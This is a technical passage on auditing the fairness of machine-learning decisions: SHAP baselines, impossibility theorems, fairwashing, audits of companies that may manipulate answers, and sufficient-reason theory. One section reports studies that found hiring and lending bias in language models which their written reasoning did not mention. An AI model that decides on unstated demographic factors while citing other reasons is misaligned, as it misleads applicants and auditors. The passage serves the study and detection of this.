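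Counterfactuals can also be used in such an analysis. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure called burden, which is the average distance between a group's members and their counterfactuals. If denied applicants in Group 1 needed £2,000 more income on average and those in Group 2 needed £6,000, Group 2's burden would be three times as large, even if the lender approved both groups at the same rate. The result depends on how the analyst measures distance, especially when the counterfactuals change several features.

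### Global surrogates

To build a global surrogate, an analyst collects a suitable sample of cases, records the original model's decision on each, and trains a readable model to predict those decisions instead of the true outcomes. This needs only black-box access to the original model. The analyst then measures fidelity, the share of new cases on which the two models agree.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still have a different approval gap from the model it imitates. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that the two models' demographic parity gaps differ by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups. Take the invented lender that approves 65 of 100 applicants in Group 1 and 45 of 100 in Group 2. Suppose a surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves ten Group 2 applicants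 whom the lender denied. It agrees with the lender on 190 of the 200 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but its approval gap is 10 points instead of 20.

The form of the surrogate also affects what it shows. The best additive surrogate for the A-and-Z model gives everybody a score of 0.5 and shows no effect of A. A decision tree with four leaves can copy the model exactly, but an algorithm that builds the tree one split at a time may stop before finding it, because splitting on either feature alone doesn't improve the fit.

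### How credit moves between a protected feature and its proxy

SHAP has to define what it means for a feature to be missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this definition often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley methods. One option is to fill in missing features from a single reference file, called a baseline. For the approved applicant with A = 1 and Z = 0, the four possible baselines give these values:

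| Baseline | Value of A | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, Z = 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A = 1, Z = 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A = 0, Z = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, Z = 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of A = 0 and Z = 0, changing A turns a denial into an approval, so A gets all the credit. With a baseline of A = 1 and Z = 1, changing Z does this instead. All four rows are correct calculations, and their average is the +0.25 found earlier. A lender could therefore choose a baseline that gives the protected feature no credit for this approval.

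When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how missing features are filled in. Suppose now that A and Z always match, because everyone in Group 1 lives in one postcode area and everyone in Group 2 in another. Marginal Shapley values fill in a missing feature from the whole population, regardless of the known features, while conditional values use only people who share those known features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values but often estimate them by assuming that the features are independent, which produces marginal values.

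*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that uses one feature and ignores another that always equals it. Conditional values give both features the same credit, because knowing the ignored feature reveals the other. A third method, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), sets features to chosen values and accounts for the effects on other features. The table applies all three methods to an approved applicant, assuming that half of applicants are approved and that group membership determines postcode but not the reverse.

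| Type of Shapley value | Model uses only postcode | Model uses only group |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Group 0, postcode +0.5 | Group +0.5, postcode 0 |
| Conditional | Group +0.25, postcode +0.25 | Group +0.25, postcode +0.25 |
| Causal | Group +0.25, postcode +0.25 | Group +0.5, postcode 0 |

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values, because only the inputs that a model uses can cause its output. Others disagree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) contrasts Adler and colleagues, who want a method to detect indirect influence, with Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. In a fairness assessment, marginal values are more useful for finding direct use of a protected feature, and conditional values for finding that the model's inputs carry information about it. Marginal values rely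 on the model's outputs for people who may not exist, such as a Group 1 member in Group 2's postcode area. Conditional values require an estimate of how all the features are related, and causal values require a causal model.

A low importance score for a protected feature is weak evidence that a model is fair. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports that race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010 in a neural network trained on US census income data, but the demographic parity ratio between racial groups was 0.564, far below the four-fifths threshold. The paper attributes the difference to proxies for race.

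Retraining a model can also change which features an explanation ranks as most important. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when a proxy and an innocent feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, their SHAP ranking after a lender retrains the model with a new random seed is close to a coin flip. In their lending example, income ranks highest in one version of a model and the debt-to-income ratio ranks highest in another, so the same applicant could get different official reasons for a denial.

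The condition about equal importance matters because, in Caraker and colleagues' simulations with correlations of 0.7 or less, a 15% difference between the features' true effects was enough to settle the ranking. The theorem concerns retrained models, so the SHAP values of one fixed model can still be correct. However, a lender could keep retraining until the proxy ranked low. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the features cannot be separated.

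### What attributions cannot reveal

Feature attributions have limits even when people agree on a baseline and a method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution can show how a model would respond if one feature changed. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a 40-year-old applicant's score would stay flat or rise as the age entered went from 35 to 45.

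Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the applicant. The theorem makes two assumptions:

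- The feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways within the range and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

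Suppose the auditor has a rule for deciding from the attributions whether the score is flat or rising. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability that the rule gives the verdict "rising" for any rising model, and specificity the lowest probability that it gives the verdict "flat" for any flat model. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that detects each rising model at least 90% of the time must therefore also mislabel some flat model as rising about 90% of the time or more. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "rising" at random 90% of the time.

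The reason is easiest to see when a model uses only age. By completeness, the attribution to age is then the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. Suppose the applicant is 40, and one model gives a flat score of 0.5 from age 35 to 45, while another rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over the same range, passing 0.5 at age 40. If both models average 0.5 over the baseline data, both give age an attribution of zero. Lowering the flat model's scores for people over 60 until its average is 0.3 raises its attribution to +0.2, although its scores near age 40 haven't changed.

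SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not show that the two are incompatible, contrary to Caraker and colleagues' summary. The theorem also does not cover the A-and-Z model, whose features have only two values, or a protected feature with two recorded values. An auditor can switch the value of such a feature and see whether the decision changes. The theorem matters more for age and for finely graded proxies, such as a neighbourhood's average income.

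It is also a worst-case result, and attributions could be more reliable for the models that lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight tabular and image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the model's responses with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, as in an ordinary black-box audit.

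### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how much the accuracy of explanations varies between groups. They tested LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate (an additive model and a small decision tree) on four datasets. The table gives their results for LIME on neural networks. Fidelity here is the share of decisions that the explanation reproduces, and the gaps are in percentage points.

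| Data | Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,842 people in US census data | High income | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| 20,427 law students | Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| 21,139 intensive-care patients | Death | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 6,150 criminal defendants | Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

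No gap between groups exceeded 2.4 points when the model was a logistic regression, which is much closer to the weighted sums that LIME fits. The size of the gaps also depended partly on the measure. On the census data, the gap of 20.6 points shrank to 3.0 when the researchers measured how well the explanation ranked people instead of whether it reproduced each decision. On the law-student data, the worst group fell 13.5 points below average for the additive surrogate and 11.5 for the tree surrogate. Retraining LIME to concentrate on its mistakes reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but balancing the groups in the tree's training data did not help consistently.

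Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared six explanation methods on German credit records, student performance data and COMPAS. Besides fidelity, they measured whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeated runs agreed, and how many features an explanation used. Differences between groups were statistically significant in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%). The rate was 33.3% for integrated gradients, 29.6% for SHAP and 11.1% for LIME. If there were no real differences, about eight significant results would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level. Eleven of the 30 were differences in the number of features, which Dai and colleagues do not consider a fault in itself, because the model may really use more features for one group.

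The two studies seem to disagree about SHAP because they measured different things. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gaps when SHAP used every feature, since SHAP values always add up to the model's score and so reproduce every decision. Dai and colleagues tested whether each explanation ranked the right features highest, which SHAP can fail to do even when it accounts for the whole score. They left the five highest-ranked features unchanged, added small random changes to all the others, and recorded how far the score moved.

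These results are from 2022 and come from small models. Researchers have since studied what explanations contain and what people can do with them. In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard trace unequal explanations to how the model represents each group, a mismatch between the model and the explanation method, and differences in how easily people can act on the advice. They also propose a standard of "epistemic fairness", under which every group can understand and use explanations equally well, and note that no existing metric measures it.

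### The reasons that language models give

Employers and lenders can also ask a language model to assess a CV or loan application and give reasons for its decision. The model then writes its own explanation, often as a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes before its answer. An auditor can test this explanation by changing only the names on the documents to suggest a different race or sex, then checking whether the decisions change and whether the reasoning mentions race or sex.

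In 2025, Karvonen and Marks ran such tests in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In 1,000 pairs of otherwise identical CVs, a 12-point gap would mean that at least 120 pairs got different decisions. The bias also appeared when the only clues were subtle, such as a candidate's college affiliations, and there was no sign of it in the models' written reasoning.

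Such tests find only the biases that a researcher thinks to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, automates the search. A language model proposes features that might affect decisions, and the method then creates pairs of files, one with the feature and one without. It flags a feature if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain and the audited model's reasoning does not cite the feature as a justification. In tests on hiring, loans and university admissions, the method found unstated biases involving gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found previously unknown biases involving Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of an applicant's writing.

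Not all of these factors are unfair. An employer may need someone who writes good English, though that preference could also be a proxy for national origin. But the findings show that an auditor who reads only the reasons can miss factors that affect the decision.

### Reading a language model's activations

With white-box access, an auditor can also examine activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes while processing text. A common method starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the race or sex they suggest. The difference between the average activations for the two versions gives a direction, which the auditor can use to measure how strongly the model represents that attribute. The auditor can then change the activations along this direction and see whether the model's decisions change. This second step is needed to test whether the model uses the information,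 because finding a direction shows only that the information is present.

Karvonen and Marks used this approach to remove bias from open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found directions for race and gender with a simple artificial dataset, then set every activation to a neutral value along them. If Group 1 CVs averaged 3 on such a direction and Group 2 CVs averaged 1, they would set every CV to 2. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, and the models lost little general ability. The edit also worked in the realistic settings where written instructions had failed.

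This is stronger evidence about how the models decide than their written reasoning, because changing the activations changed the decisions. But it covers only the directions that the researchers found. A model might also represent race in another way, or respond to a proxy that the artificial dataset lacked, so the auditor still has to compare decisions on realistic files after the edit. A lender that rents a closed model usually cannot inspect its activations and has to rely on tests that change the input.

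## The argument that post-hoc explanations cannot certify fairness

The weaknesses described so far belong to particular explanation methods, and a better method might avoid them. In their May 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that no post-hoc method can certify that a model decides fairly, and they offer a proof.

### The claim and its proof

Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if people who are alike in all relevant respects get the same explanations whatever their group. Let E(X) be the explanation that a person receives, A the person's group, and R the relevant features, meaning all features except the protected one and its proxies. The condition is:

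P(E(X) ∈ S | R = r, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | R = r, A = b), for every set of explanations S, every r and every pair of groups a and b

Their Proposition 1 concerns any post-hoc method that has only black-box access. For any such method, it states, there are two models with these properties:

- One model's explanations satisfy the definition.
- The other model's explanations violate it.
- The method produces the same distribution of explanations for both models.

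The proof sketch starts with an unfair model and a fair one, then adds a hypothetical third model that matches the unfair model on real applicants' files and the fair model on the files the explanation method submits. The method receives only the answers to its own queries, so it produces the explanations that the fair model would get, even though real applicants still get the unfair model's decisions.

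Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, and that better algorithms cannot change this. They add that an auditor who relies on explanations gets a lower bound on fairness but never a certificate. This seems backwards, because a lower bound on fairness would itself certify that the model is fair to within some tolerance. An auditor who finds faults has a lower bound on unfairness, since the model is at least as unfair as those faults make it.

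### Can two models with the same explanations get different verdicts?

Whether a model satisfies the definition depends only on its explanations. Two models that have the same explanation for every file therefore either both satisfy it or both violate it, so the three properties in the proposition cannot all hold.

The proposition avoids this contradiction only because it requires the same overall distribution of explanations, which is a weaker condition. Suppose a lender explains each decision by naming its main factor, stable income is the only relevant feature, and the four kinds of applicant below are equally common.

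| Applicant | Factor named under Model 1 | Factor named under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, stable income | Income | Income |
| Group 1, no stable income | Debts | Income |
| Group 2, stable income | Income | Debts |
| Group 2, no stable income | Debts | Debts |

Under both models, half the explanations cite income and half cite debts. Model 1 satisfies the definition because its explanations depend only on income, while Model 2 violates it because its explanations depend only on group. But auditors can tell the models apart by sorting the explanations by group, so this version of the proposition does not show that explanations are useless to them.

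The proposition is also false for some methods. Suppose a lender explains every decision with "We considered your whole file." Nobody's explanation depends on their group, so no model violates the definition, not even one that denies everyone in Group 2. Popoola and Sheppard themselves warn that fair explanations do not make a model fair.

The proof sketch does support the narrower claim that a finite number of answers does not determine how a model behaves on other inputs. That claim is true but has little to do with explanations, because it applies just as much to an auditor who ignores them and compares decisions directly.

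The argument does not rule out every kind of certificate. It applies only when the model behaves differently on the auditor's queries than on real files. If the auditor draws the queries at random from real files, and the model stays the same, the sampled decisions are evidence about the rest. An ordinary statistical audit can therefore certify demographic parity to within a tolerance.

### When black-box access is enough

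If a classifier has only a few possible inputs, an auditor can try them all. Four yes-or-no features, one of them protected, give 16 possible inputs. An auditor who submits all 16 learns the whole function and can prove or disprove fairness through unawareness. With only 15, the auditor cannot rule out that the model treats the last input differently only because of the applicant's group.

With 30 yes-or-no features there are 1,073,741,824 possible files, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 12 days. With 50 features it would take about 36,000 years. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for a short scorecard but not for most commercial models.

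An auditor who knows the model's form may need far fewer queries. *XAudit* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, one query with a counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether the classifier uses a particular feature. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 3x + 4y is at least 25, where x and y are two features. For an applicant with x = 0 and y = 0, the closest approved point is x = 3 and y = 4, and these changes are in the same ratio as the weights. If the model ignored y, the closest approved point would leave y at 0. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn the whole classifier grows with the number of features.

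This is a counterexample to the claim that black-box explanations can never certify anything about a model's process. It holds only if the auditor knows that the classifier is linear and the explanation gives the closest point. A lender that wanted to hide its use of y could report the approved point x = 8⅓ and y = 0, which is a true counterfactual but not the closest one.

The proposition also does not cover post-hoc methods that use white-box access. Software that reads the coefficients of a trained logistic regression is a post-hoc method, and a zero coefficient on the protected feature proves that the regression satisfies unawareness. The proposition's proof relies on limited access to the model, and it makes no difference whether the explanation comes before or after training. White-box access does not guarantee success, since a person or program still has to work out what a large network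 computes. Popoola and Sheppard accept that inspecting a model's weights and training data gives stronger guarantees, but they say that even this cannot settle whether the model is fair without causal assumptions.

### Whether the test needs causal assumptions

The reason given is that explanation fairness concerns what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. Each real person belongs to only one group, so data about real people cannot show this without assumptions about what causes what.

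This argument combines two questions that need different evidence. An auditor can find out whether a model uses sex as an input without making causal assumptions, by changing only sex in a file and observing the result. Popoola and Sheppard recommend a test of this kind in their own six-step audit procedure, in which the auditor switches the protected feature and compares the two explanations.

Finding out how group membership has affected other features in the file, such as home ownership, requires a causal model. This is true whatever the evidence, even the complete text of a readable rule.

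An auditor can apply the definition without answering either question, because it compares real people in different groups who have the same relevant features, and ordinary data are enough to estimate that comparison. Deciding which features are relevant and which are proxies does require causal judgement. In the population used earlier to test the homeowner rule, 45 of the 65 people in Group 1 with a steady income own homes (69%), compared with 15 of the 40 in Group 2 (38%). Suppose the lender explains each approval by saying "You own a home." If home ownership is a proxy and steady income is the only relevant feature, people with the same relevant features get this explanation at different rates in the two groups, which violates the definition. If home ownership is a relevant feature, the same explanations satisfy it.

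### Popoola and Sheppard's comparison with interpretable models

Popoola and Sheppard set out five axioms for fair explanations and compare how well three approaches can satisfy them. One approach, explanation-aware training, penalises a model if its explanations differ between groups.

| Axiom | What it requires | Post-hoc explanation | Explanation-aware training | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
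| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual stability | Switching only a person's group barely changes the explanation | No | Partial | Yes |
| Distributional parity | Explanations have a similar distribution in each group | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on an explanation costs each group about the same on average | Partial | Yes | Yes |
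| Epistemic accessibility | Every group can understand, contest and act on explanations equally well | No | No | Partial |

The four "Yes" entries for interpretable models do not hold for every readable rule. Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least £30,000 and women who earn at least £35,000. Anyone can understand this rule, but it violates the first four axioms. A man and a woman who both earn £28,000 get different explanations, and switching an applicant's sex changes the explanation. Men and women as groups receive explanations with different thresholds. The woman would have to earn £7,000 more to be approved, while the man would have to earn only £2,000 more. The rule list that predicts arrest partly from sex also violates counterfactual stability.

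Popoola and Sheppard use "Yes" to mean that an approach can satisfy the axiom by design. A developer can build a readable rule that ignores sex. But by the same standard, the "No" for post-hoc explanations under counterfactual stability is wrong. If an opaque model never receives the applicant's sex, switching it leaves the model's inputs unchanged, so the SHAP values stay the same. The table seems to compare what a well-designed interpretable model could satisfy with what a post-hoc method could guarantee for any model.

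Two other entries are doubtful. The original table lists concept bottleneck models under interpretable models, yet the survey later warns that protected features can leak into their predictions. One of the survey's examples of explanation-aware training relies on a fast approximation of SHAP values. If small differences in SHAP values cannot certify a model as fair after training, they cannot do so during training either.

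Publishing a fair, readable rule list also does not help if the lender uses a different model. This creates the gap that the proof sketch relies on, between the model the auditor examines and the decisions applicants get. Readability does make the substitution easier to detect. The published rule predicts the decision for every possible file, so an applicant who gets a different decision has proof that something is wrong. If an auditor compares 2,995 randomly chosen real decisions with the rule and all of them match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions differ from it.

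### What Anders and colleagues proved

The survey supports its proposition with *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), but describes that paper inconsistently. Its introduction says the paper proved that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. A later section says the paper provided specific constructions and did not prove a universal impossibility.

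The later description is closer to the original, whose main theorem concerns whether explanations can differ between models that make the same decisions. The theorem assumes that realistic data vary in far fewer directions than there are input features. Photographs are the usual example, because most combinations of pixel values do not look like a photograph of anything. Under this assumption, any model whose scores do not change too steeply has a counterpart that gives exactly the same outputs on all realistic inputs, but whose explanations are close to any chosen targets. The targets can be chosen separately for each realistic input. If the data vary in d directions and there are D input features, the mean squared difference between the explanations and the targets is at most d/D, after rescaling.

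With 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, the difference is at most 0.01, so the explanations can be almost anything. With four inputs that all vary independently, as in a small table of unrelated features, d/D is 1, so the theorem does not limit the difference on this scale.

The theorem covers three explanation methods, all based on how a network's internal computation responds to its inputs. It does not cover LIME or SHAP, and it does not use axioms. The three methods normally use white-box access, so the theorem does not directly support a claim about black-box access. It shows that a model's behaviour on realistic data can place almost no constraint on its explanations, and researchers have built models whose explanations hide their discrimination.

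Anders and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which keeps only the part of an explanation that concerns changes found in realistic data. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs therefore have the same corrected explanations. In experiments, the corrected explanations were much harder to manipulate, even when the model had been trained specifically for that purpose. The correction can require a lot of computation, and for one set of images it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Because the remedy is itself a post-hoc method, the paper does not prove that post-hoc methods cannot fix the problem, although the survey says at one point that it does. Anders and colleagues conclude only that nobody should treat widely used explanation methods as proof of a fair process.

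### Choosing among many explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a separate argument that does not depend on untested inputs. It argues that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so many different explanations can fit it. This variety can be useful when everyone has the same goal, as when developers look for errors in their own model. But a lender and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests, and the lender can choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge.

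The lender has four main choices: the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data that some methods use to fill in missing features. Bordt and colleagues illustrate how much they matter on small public datasets:

- For one person in US census data, SHAP gave a large weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest weight to capital gains. Both explained the same prediction by the same model.
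- In German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- Two models trained on medical records from people with diabetes agreed on 94% of predictions, but could have different SHAP values for a patient even when their predictions matched.
- In an experiment with a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

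A regulator could remove some of this freedom by specifying the method, settings and reference data in advance. Specifying the model would be much harder, because a lender can usually give a plausible reason for preferring one accurate model to another. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with the source code and training data could check only that the explanation software works properly, and could not tell which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

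The argument is strongest for broad questions such as "Why was I denied?" Some narrower questions have a single answer. A model either would or would not approve a denied applicant if only the applicant's sex changed, so every accurate method must give the same answer. If the lender's explanations do not give that answer, the applicant needs someone who can test the model directly.

This is close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend. An examiner has to be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with its decisions. But an examiner who can do that can also measure demographic parity or equal opportunity directly, so Bordt and colleagues consider the explanations redundant. They are right that the queries are better evidence for a certificate, but explanations are still useful for suggesting which files to try.

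Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research testing this when the parties had opposing interests.

### Auditing a company that may cheat

A company can also interfere with direct tests of its decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

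The simplest protection is for the auditor to choose the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that chooses its own audit sample can select files that look representative and satisfy a fairness measure even though the full dataset does not. Statistical checks on the sample do not always detect this. The paper recommends that auditors keep access to the full dataset or the right to request more files, and finds that a larger sample is the most effective way to limit manipulation.

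Even when the auditor chooses the files, a company that recognises them can change its answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) ask whether an auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like can detect this. They prove that public knowledge is not enough, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can choose a set that is both plausible and fair, if one exists.

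Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors collect a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor suspects manipulation if the company's answers contain more errors than a good model would make. They show how to calculate the chance of detecting manipulation in advance, assuming that all plausible models are equally likely. This chance depends on the number of cases, the error threshold and how far the correct answers are from demographic parity. If the correct answers satisfy parity exactly, the method detects nothing, because altering answers to make them fairer never takes them further from the correct ones.

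In experiments on US employment data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four tests, detecting whether a person was smiling. Accurate models make few errors on that task, so altered answers stand out. In the other tests, a company could pass off some altered answers as ordinary errors.

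Godinot and colleagues try to stop the company from knowing which files matter to the audit. They first calculate that a company that does know must change at least (d − ε) × n_min answers to bring a gap d within a tolerance ε, where n_min is the number of audited files from the smaller group. The invented lender, with 100 files per group and a gap of 20 points, would have to change at least 15 answers to meet a 5-point tolerance. A company with 200 files per group that exceeded its tolerance by only 1 point would have to change at least 2.

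An auditor can detect such changes by including files for which the company's normal decision is already known, for example from its public service. If the company alters m of n answers, and the auditor includes k of these check files, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check file. With 20 perfectly disguised checks, the auditor would catch the invented lender about 79% of the time, but would catch the company that changed 2 answers out of 400 less than 10% of the time.

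In the new procedure, the company and the auditor agree on a large set of files, and the company commits to an answer for every one. The auditor then obtains the answers for a secret sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides the auditor's choices from the company and the remaining answers from the auditor. In simulated audits of a model trained on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected feature, the procedure raised the chance of detection from 36.5% to 60.1% with 20 check files and from 67.9% to 90.0% with 50. It helped much less on a hate-speech dataset where the smallest group made up only 8% of the files and the gap was under 1 point. With 50 check files, the chance of detection there rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

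The roughly doubled rates assume a cautious company. In the COMPAS example, the company needed to halve a gap of 16.4 points, which it could do in an ordinary audit by changing 39 of 1,389 answers. Under the new procedure, Godinot and colleagues assume that the company removes the whole gap to improve its chance of passing on an unknown sample, which requires changing 156 of 2,778 answers. A company that only halved the gap would change about 78, the same 2.8% of answers as in the ordinary audit, and the check files would be no more likely to expose it. But it would have only about an even chance of passing. Hiding the sample therefore forces a dishonest company to accept a higher risk of either failing the audit or getting caught.

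None of these methods stops a company from passing honestly and then replacing the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm this could do if the new model had to agree with the old one only on the audited files. Let N be the number of people in the favoured group whom the old model denied, plus the number in the other group whom it approved. These are the decisions that a company would reverse to make the gap as large as possible. If the auditor tests B files and the larger group has s people, a company that can produce any pattern of decisions can always increase the gap by at least

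(N − B)/s

when N is greater than B. The invented lender denied 35 people in Group 1 and approved 45 in Group 2, so N is 80. If the auditor tested 50 files, the lender could increase its gap by at least 30 points, from 20 to 50. That figure assumes that the auditor tested only files from those 80 people. A random sample of 50 from all 200 applicants would include about 20 of them, and the lender could increase the gap by about 60 points.

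Verma and colleagues also tested logistic regressions and neural networks on three datasets. The increases were smaller than the formula gives, because real models cannot produce every pattern of decisions. Larger audits reduced the increases but did not eliminate them.

These results are consistent with the earlier calculation that 7,012 random files are enough to estimate an approval gap to within 5 points, because that calculation assumes the model is fixed before the auditor draws the sample. A company breaks this assumption if it changes its model afterwards while keeping the same answers on the sampled files. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing a fresh random sample from decisions that applicants have already received, because the company can no longer change them. The auditor then needs a complete record of those decisions, or has to collect them from the applicants directly.

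## What makes an explanation complete

Popoola and Sheppard argue that an explanation built from a limited number of a model's answers cannot certify a fair process, because it leaves something out. A complete explanation might do better, but researchers use "complete" in at least four senses, and each supports a different conclusion about fairness.

| Kind of completeness | What a complete explanation contains | What it would show about fairness |
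|---|---|---|
| Additive | Contributions that add up to the model's output, measured from an average or baseline | Very little |
| Functional | The model's decision for every possible input | Whether the model satisfies fairness through unawareness |
| Logical | Every reason for one person's decision | Whether that decision depends on a protected feature, and sometimes whether the model's other decisions do |
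| Causal | How the features themselves arose | How much of a gap between groups comes from group membership, and by what route |

SHAP values have additive completeness, but so does any list of numbers with the right total. SHAP values can average zero for a protected feature even when that feature affects every decision, as in the A-and-Z model.

Functional completeness is much stronger, because anyone with the whole function can check whether a protected feature ever changes the answer. Some models that look opaque have a short exact equivalent. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college-admissions classifier that calculates probabilities from four features. Software can convert it into a diagram that makes the same decision for every applicant. The diagram amounts to a simple rule that admits people who passed the entrance exam and also have good grades,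 work experience or a previous application. But demographic parity and equalised odds still depend on who applies.

### Every reason for a decision

Darwiche and Hirth developed the theory of logical completeness. Their main example is a rule for admitting students:

admit = good grades and (passed the exam or male or rich hometown)

Sex and hometown are the protected features.

A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of a person's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. "Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if any value is removed. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". The table lists the sufficient reasons for four applicants, all of whom have good grades.

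| Applicant | Passed the exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | No | Yes | Yes | Admit | Good grades and male; good grades and rich hometown |
| Lisa | Yes | No | Yes | Admit | Good grades and passed the exam; good grades and rich hometown |
| Heather | No | No | Yes | Admit | Good grades and rich hometown |
| Nancy | No | No | No | Deny | Failed the exam, female and no rich hometown |

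Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. They call a classifier biased if it would make a biased decision about at least one possible person. An unbiased classifier is therefore one that satisfies fairness through unawareness.

**Theorem 4.** A decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.

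*Proof.* Suppose that a decision has a sufficient reason with no protected feature. Changing only protected features leaves that reason in place, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased. Now suppose that the decision is unbiased. The person's unprotected features alone then guarantee it. If we remove these features one at a time for as long as the rest still guarantee the decision, the remaining features form a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

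Both of Bob's reasons contain a protected feature, so the decision to admit him is biased. An auditor could easily miss this by changing one feature at a time. The school still admits Bob because of his hometown if only his sex changes, and because he is male if only his hometown changes. Changing both gives Nancy's file, which the school rejects. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, make the general point that changing features one at a time can miss a dependence that appears when several change together.

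The bias is easier to find when one protected feature appears in every reason. In an example from Darwiche and Ji (2022), *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, a different admissions rule accepts Luna for four sufficient reasons. All four include a rich hometown, so changing that feature alone reverses the decision. Darwiche and Ji also show that a complete reason contains the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. Bob's complete reason can be rewritten as "good grades, and either male or from a rich hometown". He would lose his place if his grades were worse, or if both his sex and his hometown were different.

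**Theorem 5.** A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

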